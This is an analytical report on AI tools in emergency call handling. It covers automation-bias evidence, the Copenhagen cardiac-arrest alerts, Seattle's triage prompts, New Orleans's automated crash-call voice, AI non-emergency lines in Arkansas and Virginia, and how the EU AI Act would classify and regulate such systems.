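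Pilots can make the same mistake. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport in a simulated emergency. Six of the eight who saw an AI recommendation to land at Hanover chose it without considering the traffic there, compared with one of the eight without AI support. With such small groups, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The problem also occurs outside simulations. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

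These findings may exaggerate the danger in a call centre, because many experiments give participants little reason to check the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies of reliance on AI used laypeople or online crowd workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did something close to their real work. The survey suggests that people with no stake in the outcome don't bother to review the advice.

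The radiologists show that expertise alone is not enough. They were doing a familiar task, but no patient depended on their answers, and 12 errors in 40 is more than they would expect from a product on sale. A dispatcher has a real caller on the line, which should make her more careful, but she has less time than a radiologist to look for an error.

Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's advice, does not steadily decrease as people become more familiar with AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 people in nine countries on national security scenarios. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little more knowledge were inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A dispatcher may therefore be most likely to over-rely on AI after a short introductory course,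 though answering a survey is very different from handling an emergency.

### Overlooking what the software did not flag

The Copenhagen trial could not detect omission errors because it compared only calls that the software had flagged. The software gave no alert for 15 percent of the cardiac arrests it processed, or about 166 people. It remains unknown whether dispatchers listened less carefully to those calls.

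During the trial, dispatchers had little reason to read anything into the absence of an alert. The system might have hidden an alert, or the software might not have processed the call, because overloaded servers limited it to about 75 percent of the centre's calls. In everyday use, with every alert visible and the servers working, dispatchers could come to find the absence of an alert reassuring.

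Dispatchers could cancel out the benefit of the alerts if they take the absence of one as a sign that there is no cardiac arrest. Suppose 1,000 people have a cardiac arrest and the software flags 850 of them. If the alerts raise recognition in this group by 2.6 percentage points, dispatchers recognise about 22 more arrests. But if recognition among the other 150 falls by 15 percentage points because dispatchers are less vigilant, they miss about 22 more. A trial that examined only flagged calls would overstate the benefit because it would leave out these missed arrests.

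The unflagged calls are also likely to be difficult. Lee and colleagues describe a follow-up study of the Danish software in which missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers, all of which can mislead a dispatcher too.

More accurate software could make dispatchers rely on it too much. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* states that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, making clinicians less able to spot its rare failures. Copenhagen's dispatchers distrusted a system that was usually wrong when it contradicted them. If a new version were right nine times in ten, an agency should expect dispatchers to ignore fewer alerts, but also to follow more wrong ones and overlook more emergencies when the software gives no alert.

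Long use of AI may also weaken people's own skills. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* summarises a scientific review that warns of over-reliance on AI outputs. The review cites a study in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopy was 6 percent lower after several months of working with AI. Nobody has shown a similar loss among dispatchers, but a centre would depend on their unaided skills if its software failed on a busy night.

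### Do the proposed remedies work?

One proposal is that people should make their own judgement before they see the machine's, but this may not prevent over-reliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made an initial decision before taking the AI's advice into account, and those who trusted the AI most still over-relied on it most. The proposal is plausible because judging first gives people an answer to compare with the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* set out to test the hypothesis that it would also make them more accurate, using 150 laypeople who received wrong advice while deciding whether defendants were guilty.

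For cardiac arrests, having the dispatcher judge before seeing the alert also causes delay. The Copenhagen software was usually about 20 seconds faster than the dispatcher, and holding back the alert until she had decided would lose that lead. A compromise would be to show it as soon as she has recorded whether the patient is breathing, which she has to ask anyway. Judging first is more practical in the Swedish situation, because the patients have already waited for some time and a dispatcher could enter her choice in a few seconds.

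In the Swedish trial, showing dispatchers the model's uncertainty made almost no difference to how often they followed its recommendations. A red mark meant that the model was confident, and an orange mark meant that it was not. Dispatchers followed 81.7 percent of the confident recommendations and 80.3 percent of the others, even though the model's choice was correct 78.5 percent of the time when it was confident and 67.4 percent when it was not.

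Even perfect use of the colours might not have helped much. Spangler and colleagues calculated that following the model when it was confident, and keeping the dispatcher's decision otherwise, would have given 71.8 percent correct choices, compared with 72.2 percent for always following the model. Explaining the advice may not help either. Amann and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow a system's predictions and made wrong predictions harder to recognise.

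Training people with known errors has had poor results so far. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success from exposing people to the automation's failures, teaching them about the bias or prompting them to verify the advice. Some participants made errors even after opening information that showed the automation was wrong. Awareness alone is therefore a weak safeguard. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias in its article on human oversight, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls the wording weak.

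Training might do more to stop dispatchers from ignoring alerts. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have given dispatchers more education to improve compliance. Such training would have to include the 3 percent figure, so that staff learn to treat an alert as a reason to ask again, not as a diagnosis.

The case for limiting the number of alerts rests mainly on evidence from hospitals. Between 80 and 99 percent of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant, according to research cited in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, and staff respond by silencing or ignoring them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts for patients' vital signs. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work, and in some cases staff had deliberately switched alarms off. These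 studies show that too many alarms do harm, but they don't establish how many a dispatcher can handle.

Dispatchers in Copenhagen were already sending a full cardiac arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the patients who triggered false alerts, and they had recognised most of the real arrests. Hiding an alert once the dispatcher had started that response could therefore have removed up to two-thirds of all alerts, without raising the alert threshold and missing more arrests. The reduction would be smaller in practice because many alerts appear before the dispatcher has decided.

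The drawback is that dispatchers would then see mainly alerts that contradict them, and only about 3 percent of those are right. They would be interrupted less often but would have even less reason to trust the software, so an agency should try the change on a few desks first.

Such a test should include recorded calls, some with false alerts and some with missing ones, played to dispatchers at realistic speed during a busy training shift. The agency could count how often they follow a false alert, miss an unflagged emergency or dismiss a correct alert, with and without the remedy. Otherwise it might conclude that the remedy worked because dispatchers ignored fewer alerts, without noticing that they had also started to follow false ones.

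## AI that answers and sorts emergency calls

Corti's software alerted dispatchers in Copenhagen to patients who might need more help, while the company's software in Seattle prompts dispatchers to consider sending less. A wrong alert in Copenhagen could waste an ambulance trip, but a wrong prompt in Seattle could leave somebody who needs an ambulance waiting for hours.

Suppose delaying help to an urgent patient is 20 times as bad as a needless ambulance trip. By the earlier break-even formula, a prompt to divert would have to be right more than 95 percent of the time before a dispatcher could reasonably follow it without asking more questions.

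Other centres let software answer the phone. The designs differ mainly in who has the last word and what a mistake does to the caller:

| | Seattle | New Orleans | Craighead County and Norfolk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the software does | Suggests transferring a patient to a nurse | Asks callers near a known crash whether they are reporting it | Answers non-emergency calls and completes many of them |
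| Who has the last word | The dispatcher | The caller, by saying "yes" and hanging up | Often the software |
| Harm from a mistake | An urgent patient waits for hours | Nobody responds to a new emergency | No officer comes to somebody who needs one |
| Who might notice | The nurse, or the patient calling back | Another caller, or crews at the first crash | The caller, if he objects |

### Seattle's prompts

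The Seattle Fire Department answers the city's medical 911 calls. It signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and at first used the AI only to check completed calls, according to Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. The machine-learning software began prompting dispatchers during live calls in December 2023. It now analyses every medical call and shows the dispatcher a message when a call seems suitable for a nurse.

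Seattle's fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told a city council committee that the prompt dispatchers receive depends on the caller's words, pace and tone (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). The dispatcher can transfer the call or ignore the prompt, and Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, says the department doesn't penalise anyone for ignoring it.

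The nurses work in a call centre near Dallas, Texas, for the parent company of American Medical Response (AMR), Seattle's ambulance contractor. They can give advice, arrange a video appointment, order an ambulance or send a ride-share car. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026) reports about 7,400 transfers in 2024. By AMR's count, 59 percent of the callers that year still went to hospital by ambulance and 14 percent by ride-share.

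A transfer changes how long the patient may have to wait. AMR's ambulances must normally arrive, at least 90 percent of the time, within 11½ minutes for more urgent calls and within an hour for less urgent ones. If a nurse orders the ambulance, there is no time limit and no penalty for lateness, and the city does not track the wait.

Nurses can send a call back to the Fire Department if it seems urgent after all. AMR says this rarely happens, which could mean that dispatchers choose the right callers or that nurses miss some of the dispatchers' mistakes. Dispatchers have little chance to learn which prompts were wrong, because the city doesn't know how long the patients waited.

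### The rise in transfers

In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50 percent increase in transfers to the nurse line. The department told Beekman in 2026 that the increase was 32 percent.

Even the corrected figure doesn't show whether the prompts improve how calls are sorted. Transfers would rise whether the software found minor cases that dispatchers used to miss or diverted people who needed an ambulance. More calls or better training could also have contributed to the rise.

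By a rough calculation, the 32 percent rise added about 1,800 transfers in 2024, assuming it produced that year's total of 7,400. If those callers fared like the rest, about 740 of them did not need an ambulance and about 1,060 still got one, with no limit on the wait. If one in 100 of the extra callers was an urgent case, the city would have delayed help to 18 urgent patients and avoided 41 ambulance trips for each. If five in 100 were urgent, it would have avoided only about eight trips for each delayed patient. Assuming a delay is 20 times as bad as a needless trip, the extra transfers would be worthwhile at the first rate but not at the second. Seattle has published nothing that shows which rate is closer to the truth.

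The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* infers from the increase in transfers that dispatchers follow the software more often than not. The increase alone doesn't show this, because the rate also depends on how often the software prompted them. If it prompted dispatchers on 4,400 calls that they would not otherwise have transferred, 1,800 extra transfers would mean they followed 41 percent of those prompts, but with 15,000 such calls the rate would be 12 percent.

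Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at more similar rates, but he said in 2025 that this had not happened. Some dispatchers may follow most prompts while others ignore them. If so, a patient's chance of getting an ambulance directly still depends on who answers the call.

He nevertheless said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. Validation, as the term is used here, would require error rates, and Lombard said the department had no figures to share on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers. Officials later told the council that the University of Washington was evaluating the system. The Swedish ambulance trial is a useful model because it judged each choice by how ill the patients turned out to be. Seattle's evaluators could hide the prompts on a random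 half of calls. They could then use hospital records to count the urgent cases among the patients dispatchers transferred in each half.

### Pamela Hogan's ten-hour wait

Pamela Hogan, aged 71, phoned 911 at 4:18 p.m. on 8 April 2022 because knee pain had kept her trapped in bed all day. According to the call recordings and court documents in Beekman's *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle's 911 call triage under scrutiny*, a Fire Department dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and the nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours. Hogan was already off the phone when an AMR dispatcher estimated that the ambulance would take three to four hours.

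She called back four times that evening. At 5:25 p.m. she mentioned that she had congestive heart failure, and the dispatcher replied, "We're not going to play that game." At 2:29 a.m. AMR left her a voicemail saying an ambulance was on its way. The crew didn't find her and left three minutes after reaching her building. No one found her body for six weeks.

There is no evidence that AI played a part in this. A human dispatcher transferred the call, and the live prompts began 20 months later. Corti's chief executive has written that AI has given Seattle's dispatchers "real-time, data-driven support" since 2019, but this conflicts with the department's dates. Lombard says the AI only checked completed calls in those years, and the published accounts of Hogan's calls don't mention a prompt.

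OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, links the software to a wrongful death lawsuit, but its summary is AI-generated and the dates do not support the connection.

It is also unclear whether the wait killed her. The medical examiner gave probable heart disease as the cause of death, and phone records show calls from her phone two days after she asked for the ambulance. Experts for her estate said lying immobile had probably worsened her heart problems, but experts for the city and AMR disagreed. Beekman reports in *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* that AMR settled with the estate on confidential terms in 2026, just after the estate dropped its claim against the city.

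Hogan's case still matters for judging the prompts, because they encourage dispatchers to handle more calls the way they handled hers. Her later calls gave the dispatchers new information, but she never spoke to a nurse again. The same could happen to someone whose case the software wrongly marks as minor.

Some other cities have kept time limits for nurse-ordered ambulances, or automatically raise a patient's priority when the ambulance is late (Beekman, *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*). Those rules protect a patient whether the mistake came from software, a dispatcher or a nurse. Reassessing waiting patients whenever they call back would do the same.

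### The surveillance ordinance and the council

Seattle's callers are not told that software is analysing their call, and the Fire Department had not mentioned it on its website. The department confirmed the practice in late May 2026, two months after the Seattle Times started asking. Corti had already promoted the "real-time prompting" in a 2024 news release, and the department had demonstrated the technology to visitors from Dallas, Alaska and Taiwan, but potential customers were far more likely than patients to learn about it that way.

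A Seattle ordinance requires a public review of surveillance technology, and the department never put the prompts through one. The Next Web reports that a department spokesperson said Corti was not a surveillance technology because it does not store call audio or identify individual callers. The Next Web credits the statement to GeekWire, but GeekWire's article doesn't contain it, so the department's reasoning is less certain than the lack of a review.

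The city's test, given in Seattle IT's *Q3 2025 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025), is whether a technology's "primary purpose" is to observe or analyse the behaviour of identifiable people in a way likely to raise concerns about civil liberties, racial equity or social justice. The department could argue that the prompts' primary purpose is to sort calls. But a 911 call usually comes with a phone number and an address, so the caller is identifiable whether or not Corti's software identifies them.

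The omission looks odder because the department's own computer-aided dispatch system, which recommends which units to send, did go through surveillance review. The city auditor's office examined its use in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022). The cases differ because the dispatch system keeps records and shares them with other organisations, but the city had already accepted that software which helps dispatchers choose a response could fall under the ordinance.

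In 2019 a Seattle city privacy officer warned that this kind of AI could treat people differently by race, accent, disability or language, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary written partly with AI tools. She recommended an equity review, which might have caught such a problem, and public communication, but the department apparently did neither before using the AI on live calls. Tribune Content Agency's *Internal Report Raised Concerns About AI Use on Seattle (WA) 911 Calls* also reports the warning.

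If the software relies on pace and tone, it may misjudge a caller who speaks slowly in a second language or stays calm while having a heart attack. Nobody has shown that this happens in Seattle. The city could check by comparing how often urgent patients in different groups trigger a prompt.

The council's public safety committee questioned fire officials later in 2026. Its chair, Bob Kettle, wanted the city to track waits for ambulances that nurses order and to consider time limits. But AMR would have to agree, because it had signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Another member, Rob Saka, welcomed the department's assurance that humans stay in the loop. University researchers and civil rights experts have since urged the city to pause the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. The mayor's office has promised an update on all the city's AI uses in early 2027.

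Tracking the waits would be an improvement because it would reveal the next case like Hogan's. But it would not show how many of the waiting patients the software had flagged, so the city would also need to record whether a prompt appeared on each call.

### New Orleans: one question about a crash

The Orleans Parish Communication District, which answers 911 calls in New Orleans, uses software for a much narrower task. A rush-hour crash can prompt so many calls that someone phoning about a heart attack has to wait. Since autumn 2023, an automated voice has answered some of the crash calls.

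According to the Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the AI voice answers only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that 911 already knows about. It asks whether the caller is reporting the accident at that location. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person.

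The software tells a caller who says "yes" that 911 knows about the crash, that anyone who was in it or has more information should stay on the line, and that others may hang up. Fox News reports that the software cannot end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is. Fixed rules determine when it answers. The speech recognition appears to use machine learning, since the district trained the system on local 911 recordings to understand New Orleans accents and street names.

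The risk in this design is that a caller with a different emergency answers "yes" by mistake. It affects most such callers very little. Somebody whose husband has collapsed in a flat near the crash will not answer "yes", and would have had to wait for an operator anyway.

### A second crash round the corner

A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, or several city blocks. Suppose a van hits a parked car at a junction at 5:10 p.m., and a dispatcher logs the crash and sends help. Eight minutes later, while every operator is busy, a motorcyclist falls off his bike round a corner 150 metres away.

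A friend riding behind him is the first to call. She knows nobody can have reported this crash yet, so she says "no" and waits for an operator. Her call is enough to get help, even if everyone else makes a mistake.

But if the motorcyclist is riding alone, the first call may come from a passing driver. The voice names the junction, which sounds about right to the driver, who doesn't know the area, so he says "yes". He hears that 911 is aware of the accident. Since he isn't involved and has nothing to add, he hangs up, and nobody sends an ambulance for the motorcyclist.

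If each passer-by has a 30 percent chance of making this mistake, a crash with only one caller will go unreported 30 percent of the time. With three callers, the chance would fall to 2.7 percent if their mistakes were independent, but it is probably higher because all three hear the same question and may know the area equally badly. Crews at the first crash might notice the second, but they could miss it if it is around a corner.

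Something similar happened during the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street, when a driver ran into a crowd. Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* reports that an AI agent answered the first two calls before routing them to a person. For about 20 seconds, the incident was recorded as a hit-and-run crash. The safeguard of routing callers to a person worked, and the delay was short.

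The software is supposed to act only near a crash that somebody has already reported, so the published rules do not explain why it answered the first two calls about a new event. An earlier crash nearby would be one explanation. The episode also contradicts a promise by the district's spokesman, Jay Vise, that people reporting violent crimes or life-threatening emergencies will always hear a human voice first. The district cannot keep that promise for calls the software answers, because the software has to answer before callers can say why they are calling.

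The voice could ask a more specific question, such as whether the caller can see a white van, which would help to tell two crashes apart. The district could also have someone listen to each "yes" recording as soon as an operator is free. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, a case study by the tool's maker, reports more than 3,500 "events" in 90 days, or about 39 a day. If each is one call with 20 seconds of recording, checking them all would take about 13 minutes a day. This is much less than the time the software saves, which the district's director, Karl Fasold, estimates is at least two hours of call-taker time a day.

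### A review that found no errors

The district says it reviewed every call the software handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. Vise said "100 percent were processed properly", but IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* notes that the district did not define "properly".

The definition matters because a reviewer who checks whether the software followed its rules would pass the call in the motorcycle example. The call came from inside the circle, the driver clearly said "yes", and the voice gave the correct message. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to compare the call with police and ambulance records and look for a second crash nearby. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the reviewers did this.

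If the calls in the review were Carbyne's 3,500 events, finding no errors among them would be strong evidence that errors are rare. At 95 percent confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,170, or about 12 errors a year at 39 calls a day.

Reports also differ on how many calls the software handles. The district says it handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a crash, while Carbyne says it can be expected to handle six. The district's figure may be more recent, or it may include calls that the voice answered but did not resolve. A city thinking of buying the tool should ask how many calls the voice answered, how many went back to the queue and how many ended with the caller hanging up after saying "yes".

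Fasold says in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* that the district will not extend the tool to other kinds of 911 call until it can ensure that the tool works. He is less worried about 311, the city's line for non-emergency services, where another AI agent is due to start answering calls. He told Axios that a mistake there is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience" (*No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*, 2026). That is probably true of a question about rubbish collection, but some police departments use a non-emergency line for much more.

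### Non-emergency lines in Arkansas and Virginia

In September 2026 an automated call-taker named Lezle began answering non-emergency calls in Craighead County, Arkansas, starting with a two-day test in Jonesboro, the county's largest city. According to Jonesboro Right Now, Lezle asks a series of questions and can then transfer the caller, text a link to an online form or enter the call so that a dispatcher can send an officer.

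Early on, Lezle told some people who had been in car crashes to file a report online. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* relays a report by the local broadcaster K8 News, in which Terra Summers, a dispatcher, said her centre sends an officer to any car accident. Neither Summers nor the county said how many callers were affected or whether any were hurt.

Sending people to a form is a normal part of this design. The Phoenix Police Department, for example, uses a similar system to text a link to people whose cars have been broken into. A minor crash can sound similar because a car is damaged and nobody is in danger. The software may not have had the county's rule that crashes require an officer. If so, a test call about each kind of incident that requires an officer would have revealed the gap before launch.

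After almost two months, Lezle had taken close to 5,000 calls and completed over half without a dispatcher. The county said dispatchers' non-emergency calls fell by 56 percent over 30 days. Summers also said Lezle had saved 70 hours. If all these figures cover the same calls, each completed call saved about a minute and a half.

Norfolk, Virginia, also introduced an AI system for its non-emergency line in September 2026. WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* reported soon afterwards that staff were handling about a third fewer of these calls. WTKR later reported that the AI was handling over 40 percent of them. Amazon provides the system, which answers callers in ordinary conversation using documents the city has approved. Steven Summerlin, who manages the centre, expects it to make emergency responses faster eventually, but he gave no data showing that it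 has.

These percentages measure how much work the software takes off dispatchers, and wrong advice can improve them. A call from someone in Craighead County who accepted a link to the crash form would count as completed, and a call from someone who gave up in frustration might too.

The two centres look for errors differently. In Craighead County, dispatchers report mistakes to administrators, who fix them or pass them to the programmer. But dispatchers mainly learn about calls that reach them, and someone who files a form online never speaks to them. Norfolk receives daily reports on how many calls the system resolved, and staff can read transcripts and listen to recordings. Summerlin says staff look for questions the system couldn't answer and add the missing information, sometimes within minutes.

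That method is better at finding questions the software couldn't answer than questions it answered confidently but wrongly. Reading a random sample of completed calls each week would be a better check. If 2 percent of these calls contain serious mistakes, a sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

### Getting through to a person

Each centre has its own rules for when a caller reaches a human:

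| Centre | What sends the call to a person |
| --- | --- |
| New Orleans 911 | Any answer except "yes", or staying on the line after "yes" |
| Craighead County | The words "emergency", "breathing" or "fire", an urgent case, or a dispatcher who takes over |
| Norfolk | A request such as "I want to speak to an agent", or a need for police or fire crews |
| Charleston County, South Carolina | Speech that the system cannot understand |
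| Kitsap County, Washington | A conversation that the software flags as a possible emergency |

The New Orleans software transfers calls to a person by default, while the software on the non-emergency lines keeps them by default. If the software misunderstands a caller, she will usually reach a person in New Orleans, but on a non-emergency line she can be left talking to the software.

Craighead County's trigger words are a fixed rule, which makes them fast and easy to test. "Fire" will also transfer somebody asking about a fire permit, which does no harm beyond a little wasted time. The misses are more serious. "My husband has collapsed" contains none of the three words, and neither does "someone hit my car and my neck hurts". Those callers depend on the software's questions, or on a dispatcher who happens to be watching and takes over. (Norfolk has alert words too, such as "gunshot" and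 "not breathing", but they apply to 911 calls that a person has already answered.)

Norfolk used Charleston County's system as its model. Route Fifty's *AI bots are helping 911 dispatchers with their workload* (2023) reports that Charleston's software passes a call to a dispatcher when it cannot interpret what the caller says. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover calls that the software misinterprets without detecting the error.

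Kitsap County's assistant, Ava, is designed to assess the whole conversation, so it doesn't need a list of trigger words such as "drunk". KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a caller says he thinks he is following a drunk driver. Ava flags a potential emergency and asks him to stay on the line for a dispatcher or hang up and dial 911. A single demonstration doesn't show how often Ava misses an emergency, and a frightened caller may not know which option is faster.

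Language can also be a barrier. Ava speaks 35 languages, but Norfolk's system speaks only English because officials did not want callers to have a long conversation in another language and then reach an employee who needed an interpreter. Norfolk's callers can get an interpreter through a human call-taker, but those who speak little English must first work out how to ask the software for one.

### Telling the caller

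Ava introduces itself as an automated assistant. New Orleans does not explicitly tell callers they are speaking to AI, although the voice is obviously not human. The Orleans Parish Communication District (2023) announced the tool before launching it, but evidently few residents noticed. When a newspaper wrongly reported in August 2026 that AI would replace the city's human call-takers, worried people phoned council members and the mayor's office.

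Seattle's callers are the least likely to discover on their own that AI is involved, because they hear only a human dispatcher. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that people have no real alternative to calling 911, and that a person wrongly sent elsewhere "has a right to know how it happened".

An announcement at the start of each emergency call would be a poor way to respect that right, because it would take up time when seconds may count, and a patient with chest pain can't sensibly decide whether to object. Public notices don't delay calls. Benton County Emergency Services in Washington state, for instance, uses its notice *Aurelian Call Assistant* to tell residents what its AI will handle, that people will answer all 911 calls and that staff review the software's summaries.

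Seattle's dispatchers, too, could tell patients about the software at a better moment. Once a dispatcher has decided to transfer a patient, she could say that software suggested the transfer and that the patient can call back if anything changes. This would take a few seconds on the calls where telling patients matters most.

The Seattle Fire Department already takes more precautions with another Corti product. Its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a trial in which software transcribes conversations between paramedics and patients. Crews tell patients about the software where possible and do not use it if they object. The paramedic also checks the transcript before copying anything into the medical record. Patients cannot similarly refuse the Corti software that helps decide whether to send an ambulance.

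## Laws and liability for dispatch decisions

A city in the European Union that installed prompts like Seattle's in 2028 would have to assess how they might harm callers, keep logs, and tell callers that software was used in the decision. Seattle has no such duties under the US federal rules on high-impact AI, which bind only federal agencies. A Seattle patient who waited too long because of a wrong prompt would have to sue under state law, and courts often protect emergency services from such claims.

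### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, most of the duties that matter to a call centre apply only to uses classed as high-risk, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) of that list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers AI systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons". It also covers systems that dispatch or prioritise police, firefighters or medical aid, or that triage emergency patients. Software that only follows rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so a fixed questionnaire that ranks calls is exempt even if it delays more ambulances than a learned model would.

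The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give detailed examples. Even the final version will not be binding, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A system can still be high-risk when a person makes the decision. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that listens to live calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker classify them, which describes Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts almost exactly. Another example is software that flags urgent calls in a queue, even though a call-taker decides what to do about them.

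If the systems described so far all operated in the EU, the draft would probably sort them like this:

| System | Likely status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copenhagen's alerts, Seattle's prompts | High-risk | They classify emergency calls |
| New Orleans's crash question | Probably high-risk | It sorts 911 calls, though the vendor could argue that the task is narrow enough for an exemption |
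| Call transcription | Outside | It does not judge the call |
| Smoke camera that sends staff a picture and a location | Outside | Staff decide whether and where to send crews |
| Smoke camera software that also recommends or sends crews | High-risk | It helps decide the dispatch |
| Gun camera or gunshot sensor that only raises an alert | Probably outside | Same test as the smoke camera |
| Earthquake warnings to phones | Outside | They do not dispatch anyone |

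Software that reports an emergency nobody has phoned in falls under these rules only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. That purpose is what the supplier states in its instructions and advertising, so two suppliers selling the same model could face different duties if they state different purposes.

A buyer can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing how it is used. Suppose the invented city buys its bus-station software as an aid for the security desk, and its technicians then link it to the dispatch system so that any score above 0.95 sends a patrol car. Under Article 25, the city then takes on the supplier's duties, including testing and technical documentation.

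Leaving pure detectors out of the category is defensible for smoke. A false smoke alert usually leads to a look at another camera or a wasted trip, and heavy paperwork might stop a small fire service from buying something useful. The exclusion is harder to defend for guns. The Kenwood system only showed people a picture, so it would probably fall outside the category, yet officers ended up handcuffing four teenagers. Weapon detection is also missing from the Act's separate list of high-risk police uses, whose five entries are predicting who will become a victim, lie detection, weighing evidence, predicting who will offend, and profiling.

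Some of the draft's distinctions will be hard to apply. A transcription tool that picks out relevant keywords is not high-risk, but a tool that detects keywords suggesting a medical emergency is. A vendor might escape the duties by removing the urgency rating and leaving "not breathing" highlighted on the screen, which would affect the dispatcher much as the rating did. Software that helps position firefighters before a fire is high-risk in one example but exempt as a preparatory task in another, although people make the final decision in both.

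### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. The later date could matter for triage software that legally counts as a medical device.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that the new dates are fixed. A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply even without such a change, by a deadline that the original Act set at August 2030. A call centre that buys software in November 2027 could therefore have much longer to comply than one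 that buys the same product a month later.

Since August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, so callers to a European police line must be told when the voice answering them is automated.

### What suppliers and call centres must do

The Act divides the work between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, here the agency that uses it:

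| | Provider | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, reject its output and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Errors | Test the system and state its accuracy in the instructions | Monitor it, suspend it if it becomes dangerous and report serious incidents |
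| Effects on people | Manage known and foreseeable risks | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |

Public bodies must carry out the fundamental rights assessment for most Annex III systems they use. A call centre has to state how often it will use the software, which groups the software could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the centre will do if the harm occurs. If Seattle had faced this duty, it would have had to deal with its privacy officer's warning before the prompts went live.

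An agency that deletes its logs after six months, the legal minimum, may be unable to show later what the dispatcher saw. Families can take far longer than that to find out that software handled a call, and lawsuits often begin a year or more after the event.

Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a state-run call centre may face no fine.

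### The problem with being "aware" of automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias. A vendor might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, but a dispatcher who has read it and knows about the bias may still accept a wrong alert at the end of a long shift with three calls waiting. Warnings and training had little success in the experiments on electronic prescribing, so there is no good reason to expect more from a manual.

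*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, rejects the minimal reading. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and the paper argues that measures fail this requirement if they do not make automation bias less likely. This reading makes sense, but no court has to follow it.

The duty also falls on the provider, which has less control over the problem than the agency does. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the agency controls workload, staffing and what happens to a dispatcher who overrules the software. Article 26 requires the agency to give overseers training and support but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles together oblige the agency to deal with the causes it controls.

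They also see a risk that providers will try to protect themselves by designing systems that encourage people to distrust them, because the Act names over-reliance but not under-reliance. In Copenhagen, where dispatchers already ignored most of the alerts that contradicted them, more distrust would have made the software even less useful.

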